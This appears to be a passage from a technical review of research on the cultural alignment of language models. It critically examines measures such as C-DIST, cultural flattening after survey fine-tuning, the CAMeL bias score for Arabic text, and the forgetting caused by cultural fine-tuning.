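A model that has learned about several cultures should also treat them differently. Adilazuarda and colleagues, who trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures on survey data, proposed a measure of this called cultural distinctiveness, or C-DIST. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be the score of the adapter for culture *i* on a test for culture *j*. Then

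C-DIST = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ.

On the Korean test, for instance, the formula divides the Korean adapter's score by the best score of any adapter. C-DIST is 1 if each culture's adapter gets the best score on that culture's test. In these tests, the model judges whether a text is offensive, so C-DIST measures how a model applies values rather than which survey answers it gives.

With survey data alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.76. On average, then, the adapter made for a culture did only about three quarters as well as the best adapter on that culture's texts. Adilazuarda and colleagues then added two kinds of material, Wikipedia articles about each culture and the short scenes about etiquette from NormAd:

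| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey + Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey + NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

They conclude that such narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct. The table supports this for NormAd but not for Wikipedia. Using all three sources together was no better than using the survey alone for Llama, and it was worse for Gemma and Qwen. Adding NormAd also raised Llama's score for spotting offensive texts from 29.6 to 40.9, but changed Gemma's and Qwen's scores by less than one point.

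Ten copies of the same adapter would score a perfect 1 on C-DIST, because no copy could beat another on any test. A higher score can therefore mean that the adapters have become better at their own cultures or more alike. Adilazuarda and colleagues compared how the adapters ranked on each test, and with NormAd the matching adapter came out ahead more often, which supports the first explanation for Llama. A low score can also arise if some adapters follow instructions better than others, since they would then win on other cultures' tests. About 11% of Llama's replies were still unusable even after survey training had halved the share.

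Survey training also lowered scores on MMLU, an exam of factual knowledge. The survey adapters averaged 42.8, compared with 45.4 for Llama without the added training. With NormAd added, the average rose to 50.4, but with NormAd alone it fell to 19.6, probably because the models no longer answered in the required form. Changes this large reflect how a model formats its answers more than what it knows.

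### Cultural flattening

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, directly measured whether a model's survey answers still differ between countries after fine-tuning. They took 31 questions from the World Values Survey and 80 respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Bolivia, Tajikistan and New Zealand. Six open models answered each question in the role of each respondent, using a prompt that gave the person's country, region, age, sex, education, social class and marital status. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,324 examples of answers to the same questions, drawn from 20 other people per country, and repeated the test.

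They scored the similarity of two answers as

S = 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1)

for a question with *k* ordered options, such as degrees of trust, and as 1 or 0 for a question whose options have no order. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real respondent's. Diversity is the average difference, 1 − S, between the model's answers for two people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100 in their results.

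Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity collapsed:

| Model | Diversity | Replies that match the most common human answer | Different options used per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% | 2.7 → 1.1 |
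| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral-0.3 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% | 2.6 → 1.2 |
| People | 37.9 | 50% | 3.6 |

After training, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 answered a question almost the same way whether they were playing a Nigerian, a Tajik or a New Zealander. The researchers call this cultural flattening. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data didn't prevent it, and Gemma-2's diversity fell to 0.5 in that version.

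They propose that the cause is majority anchoring, in which the model finds the most common answer to a question and gives it for everyone. This strategy does well on the alignment score. Suppose again that people split 50/30/20 and that a respondent's profile tells the model nothing about which answer that person gave. Always choosing the top answer matches half of the respondents. Choosing answers in the same proportions as people do is more human-like but matches only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%.

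On questions with ordered options, the models sometimes chose a moderate answer instead. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "do not trust very much", although 54% of the people they were compared with said "trust somewhat". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a safe choice that is close to most of the other answers. But under their similarity formula, always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored higher. The published percentages are also consistent with a group of only 26 people, so this example is weak evidence.

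Some of the measured collapse comes from the method. The program always took the model's likeliest answer, so a model that had learned that 50% of Nigerians and 60% of Tajiks give a certain answer would print that answer for both, and its diversity on that question would be zero. The comparison with people is also not quite fair, because the human figure of 37.9 includes disagreement between people from the same country. A better measure of how far countries are kept apart would subtract the average difference within countries from the average difference between them. Still, the researchers tested the models the same way before and after training, so the method alone can't explain why diversity fell so steeply.

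They also suggest a deeper cause, which is that neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions, where a few directions of variation (a low "rank") account for most of what the network does. They argue that if fine-tuning can use only a narrow part of the network's capacity, it will store the dominant answers and lose the finer differences between cultures. As evidence, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question, before and after fine-tuning. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the original neurons were still among the most active afterwards, and the new set was smaller.

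This shows that fine-tuning changed how the models process the questions, but it doesn't show that limited rank caused the flattening, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have proved that. The flattening may have a simpler explanation, because the models trained on 31 questions with one answer per person, and the test rewarded the most common answer. These conditions would have favored flattening even in a model with unlimited rank.

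The effect on small groups is less consistent than their discussion suggests. For each model, they picked out the Nigerian group it had matched worst, and they found that Qwen2.5's alignment with its group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. With the full training data, however, three of the six models matched their group better than before. All six did worse only when the training data left out the United States and Australia.

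None of this work tested CultureInstruct. Zhang and colleagues trained on survey answers, while CultureInstruct consists mostly of questions about facts in web pages, which are less likely to make a model memorise a majority opinion. CultureInstruct could still make a model's answers for different countries more alike in other ways. Pham and colleagues' scores can't show whether it does, because a model could give the same answers for all four countries and still move closer to each country's own answers.

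### A separate adapter for each culture

One way to keep cultures apart is to store them separately. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, present a system called CultureManager that works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes web searches about a culture, some of them tailored to a task such as detecting hate speech.
2. A search program collects and summarises pages, and GPT-4o turns the summaries into about 1,000 training examples per culture, in the format of the task.
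3. Each culture gets its own LoRA adapter.
4. When a text comes in, the unadapted model guesses which culture it belongs to, and the system switches on that adapter, or none.

They tested it on ten tasks, such as detecting abuse, stereotypes and spam, in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish. The table gives the average F1 for Llama-3.1-8B, calculated from their results for the five cultures.

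| Training | One model per culture | One model for all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.3 |
| Survey answers | 43.5 | 39.9 |
| CultureLLM's reworded survey questions | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| CultureManager | 54.9 | – |

With plain survey answers, pooling the five cultures lowered performance by 3.6 points and left the model no better than before training, which fits the idea that cultures interfere with one another. But pooling helped by 2.3 points with CultureLLM's larger set of reworded questions, so interference is not inevitable and may matter less when there is more data. CultureManager did best overall, and the CultureManager paper reports that pooling its data for all cultures lowered scores considerably. CultureManager's examples were also written in the format of the test tasks, which probably explains some of its lead over the survey methods.

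The step that picks the adapter was right more than 95% of the time on most tasks, but a text in Bengali is easy to assign to Bengali culture. A question in English from someone in Dhaka would be much harder. The system also can't distinguish groups within a culture. It wasn't tested on stated values, so nobody knows whether it would prevent the flattening seen in survey answers.

### Training for the groups a model matches worst

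Another approach is to correct only the worst errors. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked three models to rate how important God is in their life from 1 to 10. The models answered 100 times in the role of each of 63 groups, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The groups came from the United States, China and Slovakia. Slovakia stood in for Poland because Poland wasn't in the survey's seventh wave.

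To compare the answers, they used the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. If *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at *k* or below, for people (P) and for the model (Q), the distance is

W = (1/9) Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k from 1 to 9.

The Wasserstein distance suits rating scales better than the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it takes into account how far apart the answers are. If everyone in a group answers 1, a model that always answers 2 has a Wasserstein distance of 0.11, and one that always answers 10 has a distance of 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would be 1 in both cases because it treats the options as unrelated labels.

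They then fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, for the five groups it matched worst, all of them American. The training data was 1,180 questions, each with the group's most common answer. The distance fell for all five groups, by 16.8% on average. Because none of the training questions were about religion, this drop might suggest that the model learned something general about Americans.

The results for the other groups suggest otherwise. Of the 12 remaining American groups, six improved and six got worse. Slovak groups, whose average answer is close to the American one, improved by 10.4%. Chinese groups, most of whom answer near the bottom of the scale, got worse by 50.2% on average. Apparently the training had mainly taught the model to give higher numbers. After training, the five worst-matched groups were all older Chinese people. The largest distance among them was 0.439, while the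 five American groups had all started at 0.365 or less.

The same treatment failed with Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. The five groups whose answers it matched worst were all Chinese, and training on Chinese answers moved it further from four of them and closer to the Americans. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model was too small or that its earlier safety training made it less likely to give very low answers about God. Both explanations are guesses, and the evidence comes from one question and three countries. But the study illustrates how an average can hide opposite effects. Across the 58 groups that Bielik wasn't trained for, the average change was too small to be statistically significant because the Slovak gains offset much of the Chinese losses.

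Switching the adapter on only for Americans, as CultureManager would, should protect the Chinese groups, but it wouldn't help the six American groups that got worse.

### Whether a model should adopt majority values

On all of these measures, a model scores better when its answers are closer to a population's. Durmus and colleagues caution that they make no definitive claims about "ideal levels of cultural representation". If most people in a country agree that men make better business executives than women, a model improves its score for that country on their test by agreeing too. Few developers would want a chatbot to tell a woman there that she is less suited to running a company.

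There is a reasonable case for some adaptation, because a model has to have defaults, and without adjustment they will mostly be those of Americans and Europeans. A user in Cairo who asks for help with an ill father may tire of a model that keeps suggesting nursing homes. But 18.5% of the Egyptians surveyed didn't agree strongly that children have a duty to care for an ill parent, and the user may be one of them. Always giving the majority's view would serve these people badly. Matching the national distribution wouldn't help them either, because each user would get the view of a randomly chosen Egyptian.

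What counts as a good answer depends on the purpose. Someone who uses a model to try out a survey needs the full spread of opinion, including the minority views that majority anchoring removes. Someone who wants advice mostly needs a model that can describe the local norm and fit its advice to what that person wants. For advice, it is enough for the model to report that about four in five Egyptians feel strongly about this duty, without adopting the view itself.

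Models also seem to be better at estimating how a group would answer than at answering as its members would. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier work in which models came closer to human answers when they stated what percentage of a group would choose each option than when researchers sampled their replies one at a time. Researchers can check a stated percentage against the survey like any other fact, so part of the problem of values is again a problem of knowledge.

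## Preference for Western names and things in Arabic text

Pham and colleagues used CAMeL, the benchmark that Naous and colleagues built for their study of Arabic completions, to test for a preference for Western names and things. All seven models scored better after training on CultureInstruct, although the dataset is entirely in English.

### Sentences with a gap

CAMeL consists of Arabic sentences with a blank and lists of names and things that could fill it. Naous and colleagues took the sentences from posts on X (formerly Twitter) and removed the name or thing the user had mentioned. In 250 of them the setting is Arab, so only an Arab answer fits, as when the writer remembers where they prayed last Ramadan. The other 378 are neutral, such as a complaint that a dish tasted worse than anything else.

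The lists contain 20,368 entries of eight types: people's names, food, drinks, clothing, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs. They come from the public database Wikidata and from web pages, where the researchers searched for phrases like "sister named" and collected the words that followed. Native speakers then sorted the results into Arab, Western (European and North American) and other. These categories are coarse. All mosques count as Arab and all churches as Western, which overlooks Arab Christians, and a model is not penalized for suggesting a Moroccan dish to an Iraqi.

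### The Cultural Bias Score

For a sentence *t*, *N* Arab entries *a*ᵢ and *M* Western entries *b*ⱼ, the Cultural Bias Score is

CBS = (100 / NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[P(bⱼ | t) > P(aᵢ | t)].

The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the Western entry the higher probability and 0 otherwise. The final score is an average over sentences and types.

Take an invented sentence, "I'm proud of my Arab cooking, and today I made …", with three Arab dishes and two Western ones. The model's probabilities are in brackets, and each cell gives the winner of the pair:

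| | Kabsa (0.020) | Makloube (0.004) | Mansaf (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza (0.010) | Arab | Western | Western |
| Lasagna (0.002) | Arab | Arab | Western |

The model gives the Western dish a higher probability in three of the six pairs, so the score is 50. But the dish it rates most likely is kabsa, so if it always wrote its most likely answer, it would never write a Western one. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's written answers would be Western. A model that assigned probabilities without regard to culture would also score about 50.

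The right score depends on the sentence. It is close to 0 for the Ramadan prayer, because a church would be wrong. The bad meal has no such target, since a score of 0 would require the model to rank even the rarest Arab dish above pizza, which people in Cairo also eat. Naous and colleagues add that Arabic speakers who live elsewhere may prefer suggestions that fit where they live.

In the experiments, an Arab setting made surprisingly little difference to the scores. GPT-3.5 scored 62.5 on the Arab sentences and 60.9 on the neutral ones, and BLOOM, a large multilingual model, scored 63.5 and 61.7. Putting a few Arab examples before the sentence lowered most models' scores, so the models could adjust to some extent. Adding only a tag with the word "Arab" had little effect.

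The score also depends on how the program combines token probabilities when the model splits a name into several tokens. CAMeL averages them. If "kabsa" is one token with a probability of 0.001, and "lasagna" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.9, the average for "lasagna" is 0.47, so it scores far higher than "kabsa". Its first token is very unlikely, but the other two are easy to predict once the first is there. The probability that the model writes the whole word "lasagna" is the product of the three, 0.000045, which makes "kabsa" 22 times as likely. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025), a later test for Asian languages, uses the product.

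Averaging may explain some strange results. The large version of XLM-R, an older multilingual model, rated churches as more likely than mosques in 84% of pairs on the Arab sentences. It seems unlikely that the model had learned to associate Muslim prayer during Ramadan with churches. Church names may just have more predictable endings, which would raise their average scores.

### CultureInstruct's results

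| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 51.42 | 49.17 | −2.25 |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.51 | 41.78 | −5.73 |
| Gemma2 9B | 53.06 | 47.99 | −5.07 |
| Mistral-0.3 7B | 50.38 | 49.54 | −0.84 |
| OLMo 7B | 49.01 | 42.02 | −6.99 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 50.75 | 47.60 | −3.15 |
| Qwen2 72B | 47.78 | 42.20 | −5.58 |

The average fell from 50.0 to 45.8. Pham and colleagues do not specify whether they used the Arab sentences, the neutral ones or both, which affects what the result means. On Arab sentences, a score of 42 would still be poor, because the models would rank a wrong Western answer above a right Arab one in 42% of pairs. On neutral sentences, the models would have been evenly balanced before the training and tilted towards Arab entries after it, which is not obviously an improvement.

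They also give no margin of error. Naous and colleagues repeated their test five times with random samples of 50 Arab and 50 Western entries per type, and found standard deviations of up to 5 points. An average over ten lists (names and clothing each have separate lists for men and women) should have a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points if the errors are independent. Mistral's change could easily be noise, but the falls of five points or more are too large to be noise.

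GPT-4o has no score because OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities the test needs. Naous and colleagues couldn't score GPT-4 for the same reason, so the method leaves out many of the models people use most.

### How English training could change Arabic answers

Pham and colleagues credit the multicultural knowledge in their dataset for the drop in scores, but the OLMo results make this hard to accept as the whole explanation. The Allen Institute pretrained OLMo on Dolma's English text, so the model should have learned very little Arabic. Yet its score fell the most, to 42.02, which is lower than the score of every Arabic-only model that Naous and colleagues tested (45.5 to 60.3 across the two kinds of sentence). The two groups may have run the test somewhat differently, but it would be odd if an English model had learned more about Arab life than models trained only on Arabic.

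The knowledge could still have carried over in models with better Arabic. Multilingual models partly share internal representations between languages, so an English text about Ramadan meals might affect how a model completes an Arabic sentence about them. However, there is some evidence against a strong effect. When Naous and colleagues compared embeddings, most Arabic-only models kept Arab and Western entries in separate groups, while models trained on many languages, such as XLM-R, mixed them. The models that can most easily transfer knowledge between languages may thus be the ones that distinguish these two cultures least.

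Another possibility is that the model rates Arab dishes and cities as more likely because it has become more familiar with them from the training data. But the English data has "kabsa" in Latin letters, and the Arabic word consists of entirely different tokens, so familiarity would also have to transfer through a representation shared by both languages.

The drop in scores may also be a side effect of training. A LoRA adapter changes the model's calculations in every language, including its predictions of how an Arabic word continues. Because CAMeL averages over tokens, these changes can alter the score even if the model has learned nothing about Arabs. For OLMo this seems the most likely explanation. A side effect could have lowered all seven scores, rather than raising some and lowering others, because the models were trained on the same data and given the same test.

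Comparing scores on Arab and neutral sentences would take little effort and could help explain the change. If the models had become better at recognising an Arab setting, their scores should fall mainly on the Arab sentences, while familiarity or a side effect should lower both. Familiarity should also help entries that occur in the training data more than those that don't. To test for a side effect, researchers could train the same models on ordinary English instructions. This comparison is worth making because in Attia and colleagues' Arabic experiments, a grammar control raised a cultural score more than cultural data did. Pham and colleagues trained two models on a mix of CultureInstruct and the general dataset Magpie, but they report no Cultural Bias Scores for those models. Researchers could also replace the Western names with Japanese ones in Arabic script. If Arab names gained just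 as much against the Japanese names, the change would have little to do with the West.

In *Global Gallery*, Mukherjee, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) studied the question using an English version of CAMeL and models tuned on particular languages. They found that tuning in a language helped in some contexts, but the results were inconsistent, particularly for non-Western cultures.

### Where the preference comes from

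Part of the preference comes from the Arabic text that models learn from. Naous and colleagues trained a simple model, which only counts sequences of up to four words, on each of six Arabic collections. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia showed the strongest preference for Western names and things, because many Wikipedia articles in Arabic are about Western subjects. The model trained on international news came next, followed by the one trained on web pages, many of which may be machine translations from English. The models trained on local news and posts on X showed the weakest preference.

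Sentence wording also affects the scores. Arabic speakers often leave out "I" because the verb already shows who is acting. When Naous and colleagues removed the pronoun from the neutral sentences, most multilingual models' scores fell, which they take as a sign that English-like sentences prompt Western answers. The change was small for most models, but BLOOM's score fell by 3.9 points, nearly as much as the average drop across models after training on CultureInstruct.

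Other causes lie in the Arabic language and its script. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) expanded CAMeL to 58,086 entries in both Arabic and English. Most models' bias scores were lower in English, at 15 to 30 for names and places, although they did poorly on food and drink in both languages. In a second test, which required models to pick out a name or thing from a longer text, Llama-3.3 70B found 80.7% of Arab places and 95.6% of Western ones in Arabic, but 98.6% and 99.9% in English. The model evidently has information about these Arab places but has trouble recognising them in Arabic.

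Naous and Xu found that models were most accurate on names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large web collection. Accuracy was lower for very rare names, as expected, but it also dropped for names that appeared more than a million times. Many of these very common names are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube*, for instance, is a rice and meat dish served upside down, and the word also means "flipped".

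Arabic has no capital letters to mark names, so a model has to work out from context whether a word is a name. On frequent Arab place names that are also ordinary words, even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy, compared with about 90% for most models on other frequent place names. Western names are seldom ambiguous in this way because Arabic spells them out by sound. Naous and Xu therefore describe part of the Western bias as only "perceived", because the models handle unambiguous words better and most of those words are Western. Some Western names are ambiguous too, such as "Yvonne", which can have the same Arabic spelling as "iPhone". These names would make a good test of the explanation, but Naous and Xu did not run one.

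Models also make errors because Arabic shares its script with other languages. The name of one Moroccan town, for example, is also the Farsi word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab places and foods whose names were common in Farsi, Urdu and similar languages.

Tokenization makes this worse. The usual method merges frequent strings of letters into single tokens, so a common word like *makloube* may become one token that stands for both the dish and the adjective. Models did worst on names that were a single token, and better on names split into several. The problem was greatest in models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which have more whole words as tokens, even though developers usually enlarge a model's vocabulary to make it better at a language. English questions and answers about Arab culture don't help a model separate the two meanings of an Arabic word, so a dataset like CultureInstruct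 can't be expected to remove this part of the preference.

### Other languages and written answers

*Camellia* extends the method to nine languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. Naous and colleagues tested four open models. Even in sentences where only a local answer fits, the models' average rate of preferring the Western entry was usually 30 to 40%. The rates were only slightly higher in neutral sentences. Individual results ranged from about 5% for food in Chinese and Urdu to nearly 75% for authors in Vietnamese and Japanese.

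In *Camellia*, the models did worse in English, with scores of 40 to 70, which is the opposite of the Arabic result. Naous and colleagues suggest that English training text contains too little about Asian names and things. Multiplying token probabilities could also contribute, because a Gujarati name in Latin letters probably splits into more tokens than "Jessica", and every extra token lowers the product. Naous and colleagues also found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has more tokens in Chinese, Japanese and Korean script than Llama-3.3 and scored better in those languages, while Llama had more tokens and scored better in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about large Arabic vocabularies, since a medium-sized vocabulary may be best.

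Tests that score written answers can include closed models because they don't need word probabilities. *MAKIEval* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o mini, write short texts in 13 languages on subjects such as a person having dinner. Some prompts named a country and others gave no hint of one. A program then picked out the dishes, books or clothes and looked up their origins in Wikidata. The models generally showed more cultural awareness in English, as in the Arabic gap-filling test but not in *Camellia*. Gaps in Wikidata weaken this approach. For example, the *Camellia* team found only 24 Indian dishes there with names in Malayalam. *MAKIEval* also covers only one Arab country, the United Arab Emirates.

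Other evidence from written text is less systematic but supports the same conclusion. Professional writers who tested a storytelling tool for *Fabula* (2026) complained that it gave characters Western names and made them white and middle class when the writers had deliberately left such details open. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) reports a Western default with Chinese prompts as well. It also cites earlier work in which models often described non-Western cultures as "traditional" but rarely used the word for Western ones. A model that did this could still get a perfect Cultural Bias Score if it always chose the local dish.

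Naous and colleagues also asked models, including GPT-4, for Arabic stories about characters with Arab or Western names. The Arab characters were more often poor, and many of their stories began with a birth into a poor and modest family. More cultural knowledge may not fix this. *TALES* (2025), a study of stories set in India, found that models misrepresented cultures they had the relevant knowledge about. Pham and colleagues used only the gap-filling part of CAMeL, so they did not test whether CultureInstruct changes the stories.

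## What cultural fine-tuning costs in general ability

Pham and colleagues also gave four of their models three tests unrelated to culture. After training on CultureInstruct, all four showed catastrophic forgetting, doing worse on all three tests, though most of the losses were small.

### Why narrow data makes a model forget

Fine-tuning a model only on answers about culture can easily make it worse at arithmetic, because both abilities depend on the same weights and the training loss doesn't measure arithmetic errors. Broader data includes arithmetic questions throughout training, so the weight updates also correct those errors.

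Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show the effect in a tiny model of 2 million weights. They taught it four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Each time the model learned a new task, it lost the ability to do the earlier ones. They then repeated the experiment with a technique called replay. Before each new task, the model wrote its own examples of the old tasks, and the researchers mixed these into the training data. With replay, the model no longer forgot the earlier tasks.

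Replay works only if the model has spare capacity for the new material. Even with replay, a model of 6 million weights pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight couldn't improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, whereas a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could. Lowering the learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller, reduced forgetting but required proportionally more adjustments.

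*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) links the damage from each training step to how poorly the new data fits the model. The fit is usually worst at the start of training. Some of CultureInstruct's answers are a single letter, which a chat model would rarely give unprompted. Some of the damage from the first steps may therefore come more from the format of the answers than from their cultural content.

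### CultureInstruct's losses

In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene. CommonsenseQA has five-option questions about everyday life, and GPQA has very hard questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Model | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 75.31 → 74.06 | 76.00 → 74.61 | 29.91 → 27.90 |
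| Qwen2 7B | 79.25 → 76.73 | 80.02 → 73.59 | 34.15 → 32.28 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 84.27 → 83.97 | 80.10 → 73.05 | 41.29 → 39.96 |
| Qwen2 72B | 86.16 → 85.41 | 88.04 → 87.71 | 39.06 → 36.38 |

The average loss is 2.3 points, compared with gains of 9 to 20 points on CulturalBench for the same models. Many of the individual losses are small enough that they could be chance. The main set of GPQA, for example, has only 448 questions, so a two-point loss is about nine questions. But chance cannot explain the two large losses on CommonsenseQA or Qwen2 7B's loss on HellaSwag, and it is unlikely to explain why all twelve scores fell.

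The largest drop is Llama-3.1 70B's 7 points on CommonsenseQA. It is also the strangest, because the model ended up below the tuned Llama-3.1 8B on that test but lost only 0.3 points on HellaSwag, which also tests common sense. The model may have started to phrase its answers in a way that the scoring program misread, but Pham and colleagues don't publish the replies needed to check this. They attribute the losses in general to forgetting and to the difference in subject between their data and the tests.

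Practice with multiple-choice questions looks like a weak explanation for the gains of 9 to 20 points on CulturalBench, because scores fell on CommonsenseQA and GPQA, which are also multiple-choice tests. Such practice should have raised those scores or at least kept them from falling. The models may already have handled the format well, but then practice would not have raised their CulturalBench scores either.

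### What an average hides

A small change in a score can conceal a lot of forgetting. Qwen2 72B lost 0.33 points on CommonsenseQA, or four questions if the test was the usual set of 1,221. It may have forgotten four answers and learned none, or forgotten 100 and learned 96. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the questions that a model gets right before training and wrong afterwards. Some of these are only lucky guesses that didn't repeat. With *k* options and accuracies of *a* before and *b* after, they estimate the share of such cases as

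(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1),

and the share of questions whose answer the model really knew at the start as

(ka − 1) / (k − 1).

Both formulas assume that a model guesses at random on questions it can't answer. For Llama-3.1 8B on GPQA, the first gives 17% and the second 6.5%. By the second formula, the model could probably answer only about 29 of the 448 questions without guessing, so it had very little to lose. GPQA is therefore a poor test of forgetting for the smaller models, and their two-point losses on it are weak evidence of how much scientific knowledge they lost.

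Harmon and colleagues applied their method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Ordinary instruction tuning, the step that turns a raw model into a chatbot, caused low to moderate forgetting overall but more in culture and knowledge. Pham and colleagues started with Llama and Qwen2 models that had already been instruction-tuned. Some of what CultureInstruct appears to teach may therefore be material that the models knew after pretraining but could no longer produce. Some of the losses may also be failures to recall what the models still know.

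### TruthfulQA and ToxiGen

Pham and colleagues gave the two smaller models two further tests, and the scores barely changed. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Accuracy at picking the one true answer fell from 36.84% to 36.79% for Llama and from 38.80% to 38.77% for Qwen2. The other two TruthfulQA scores fell by 0.06 to 0.16 points. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements used to test hate speech detection, Llama's score rose from 45.85% to 45.87% and Qwen2's fell from 47.77% to 47.73%.

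Some of these changes are too small to come from a single run. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so one answer changes the score by 0.12 points, and a loss of 0.03 or 0.05 points would mean losing less than one answer. The scores before training match whole numbers of right answers (301 and 317), but the scores after training do not. The latter may be averages over several runs, though the paper doesn't mention averaging.

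If the TruthfulQA scores are right, the training didn't make the models more likely to repeat common myths. Pham and colleagues also conclude that CultureInstruct doesn't harm factual accuracy, but the scores don't establish this, because a model can reject the myth that people use only 10% of their brains and still invent a wedding custom. Inventing customs is the more likely fault here, because fine-tuning on new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones, as Kaplan and colleagues found when their model lost about 15 points on facts it had known.

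The ToxiGen result is almost worthless as evidence of safety. Before training, both models scored about what they would get by guessing between the two possible answers, so they had no ability on this task for training to reduce. Pham and colleagues also conclude that the training doesn't make the models' output more toxic, but ToxiGen measures whether a model recognises hateful statements. To support their conclusion, they would have had to examine what the models write.

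### Mixing in general instructions

The standard remedy is to mix general examples into the cultural ones. Pham and colleagues added 300,000 examples from Magpie, a dataset in which chat models wrote both the requests and the answers. They gave each model a different subset, written by a model of the same family, as a form of replay to help it retain its earlier training.

| Test | Llama-3.1 8B: before | CultureInstruct | With Magpie | Qwen2 7B: before | CultureInstruct | With Magpie |
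|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 48.81 | 59.52 | 52.79 | 47.62 | 67.46 | 62.05 |
| CANDLE | 72.20 | 79.80 | 74.50 | 77.80 | 88.00 | 81.40 |
| HellaSwag | 75.31 | 74.06 | 74.75 | 79.25 | 76.73 | 77.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.00 | 74.61 | 74.96 | 80.02 | 73.59 | 78.63 |
| GPQA | 29.91 | 27.90 | 29.24 | 34.15 | 32.28 | 32.31 |

For Llama, this was not worthwhile. The gain on CulturalBench shrank from 10.7 points to 4.0, or about ten questions, which is within the sampling error. In return, the model recovered about half of its loss on HellaSwag (0.7 of 1.25 points), a quarter of its loss on CommonsenseQA and six questions on GPQA.

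Qwen2 benefited more from the mixture. Its gain on CulturalBench shrank from 19.8 points to 14.4, but it recovered 5.0 of the 6.4 points it had lost on CommonsenseQA. It recovered little on HellaSwag and almost nothing on GPQA, and its gain on CANDLE fell by nearly two thirds. Nobody has tried the mixture on Llama-3.1 70B, which had lost the most on CommonsenseQA.

It isn't clear why general examples would undo cultural learning. If the mixed run had the same number of steps as the original, the models saw each cultural example less often, which could explain the loss, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did. The models may also have lacked the capacity to store new facts. Or some of the cultural gain may have come from a change in how the models answered, which training on Magpie's chatty replies then reversed. Training a model on Magpie alone would help separate these explanations,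 but Pham and colleagues don't report doing so.

The method of replay may also be at fault. Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and replayed general text from another model's training data. When they trained on this text in the ordinary way, the model forgot more than with no replay at all. They then used the text only to hold the model's predictions steady, by minimising

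L = L(new data) + λ · D(old model ‖ new model),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on the general text and λ sets its weight. *D* is zero as long as the tuned model predicts the same words as before. This almost entirely prevented forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, one of which was CommonsenseQA. It needs no data from the original developer either, since text that the model wrote itself worked equally well. It would be a natural thing to try with CultureInstruct.

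### Training on the cultural part of a general dataset

Sahu and colleagues found a larger loss in general ability and a smaller cultural gain. They took Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, and trained it further on the 474,800 examples that their tagger had marked as cultural in Dolci, a general instruction dataset. They used a version of Dolci with 50,000 of its English prompts translated into 66 other languages.

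In a second experiment, they kept all 3.1 million examples and added tags instead. They started from Tiny Aya Base, the same model before instruction tuning, and trained one copy on the plain data and another on the tagged data. The first two columns of scores below are from the first experiment and the last two are from the second. MGSM consists of school maths problems in 11 languages, and BBQ tests for stereotypes.

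| Test | Tiny Aya Global | After cultural examples | Base model, plain data | Base model, tagged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
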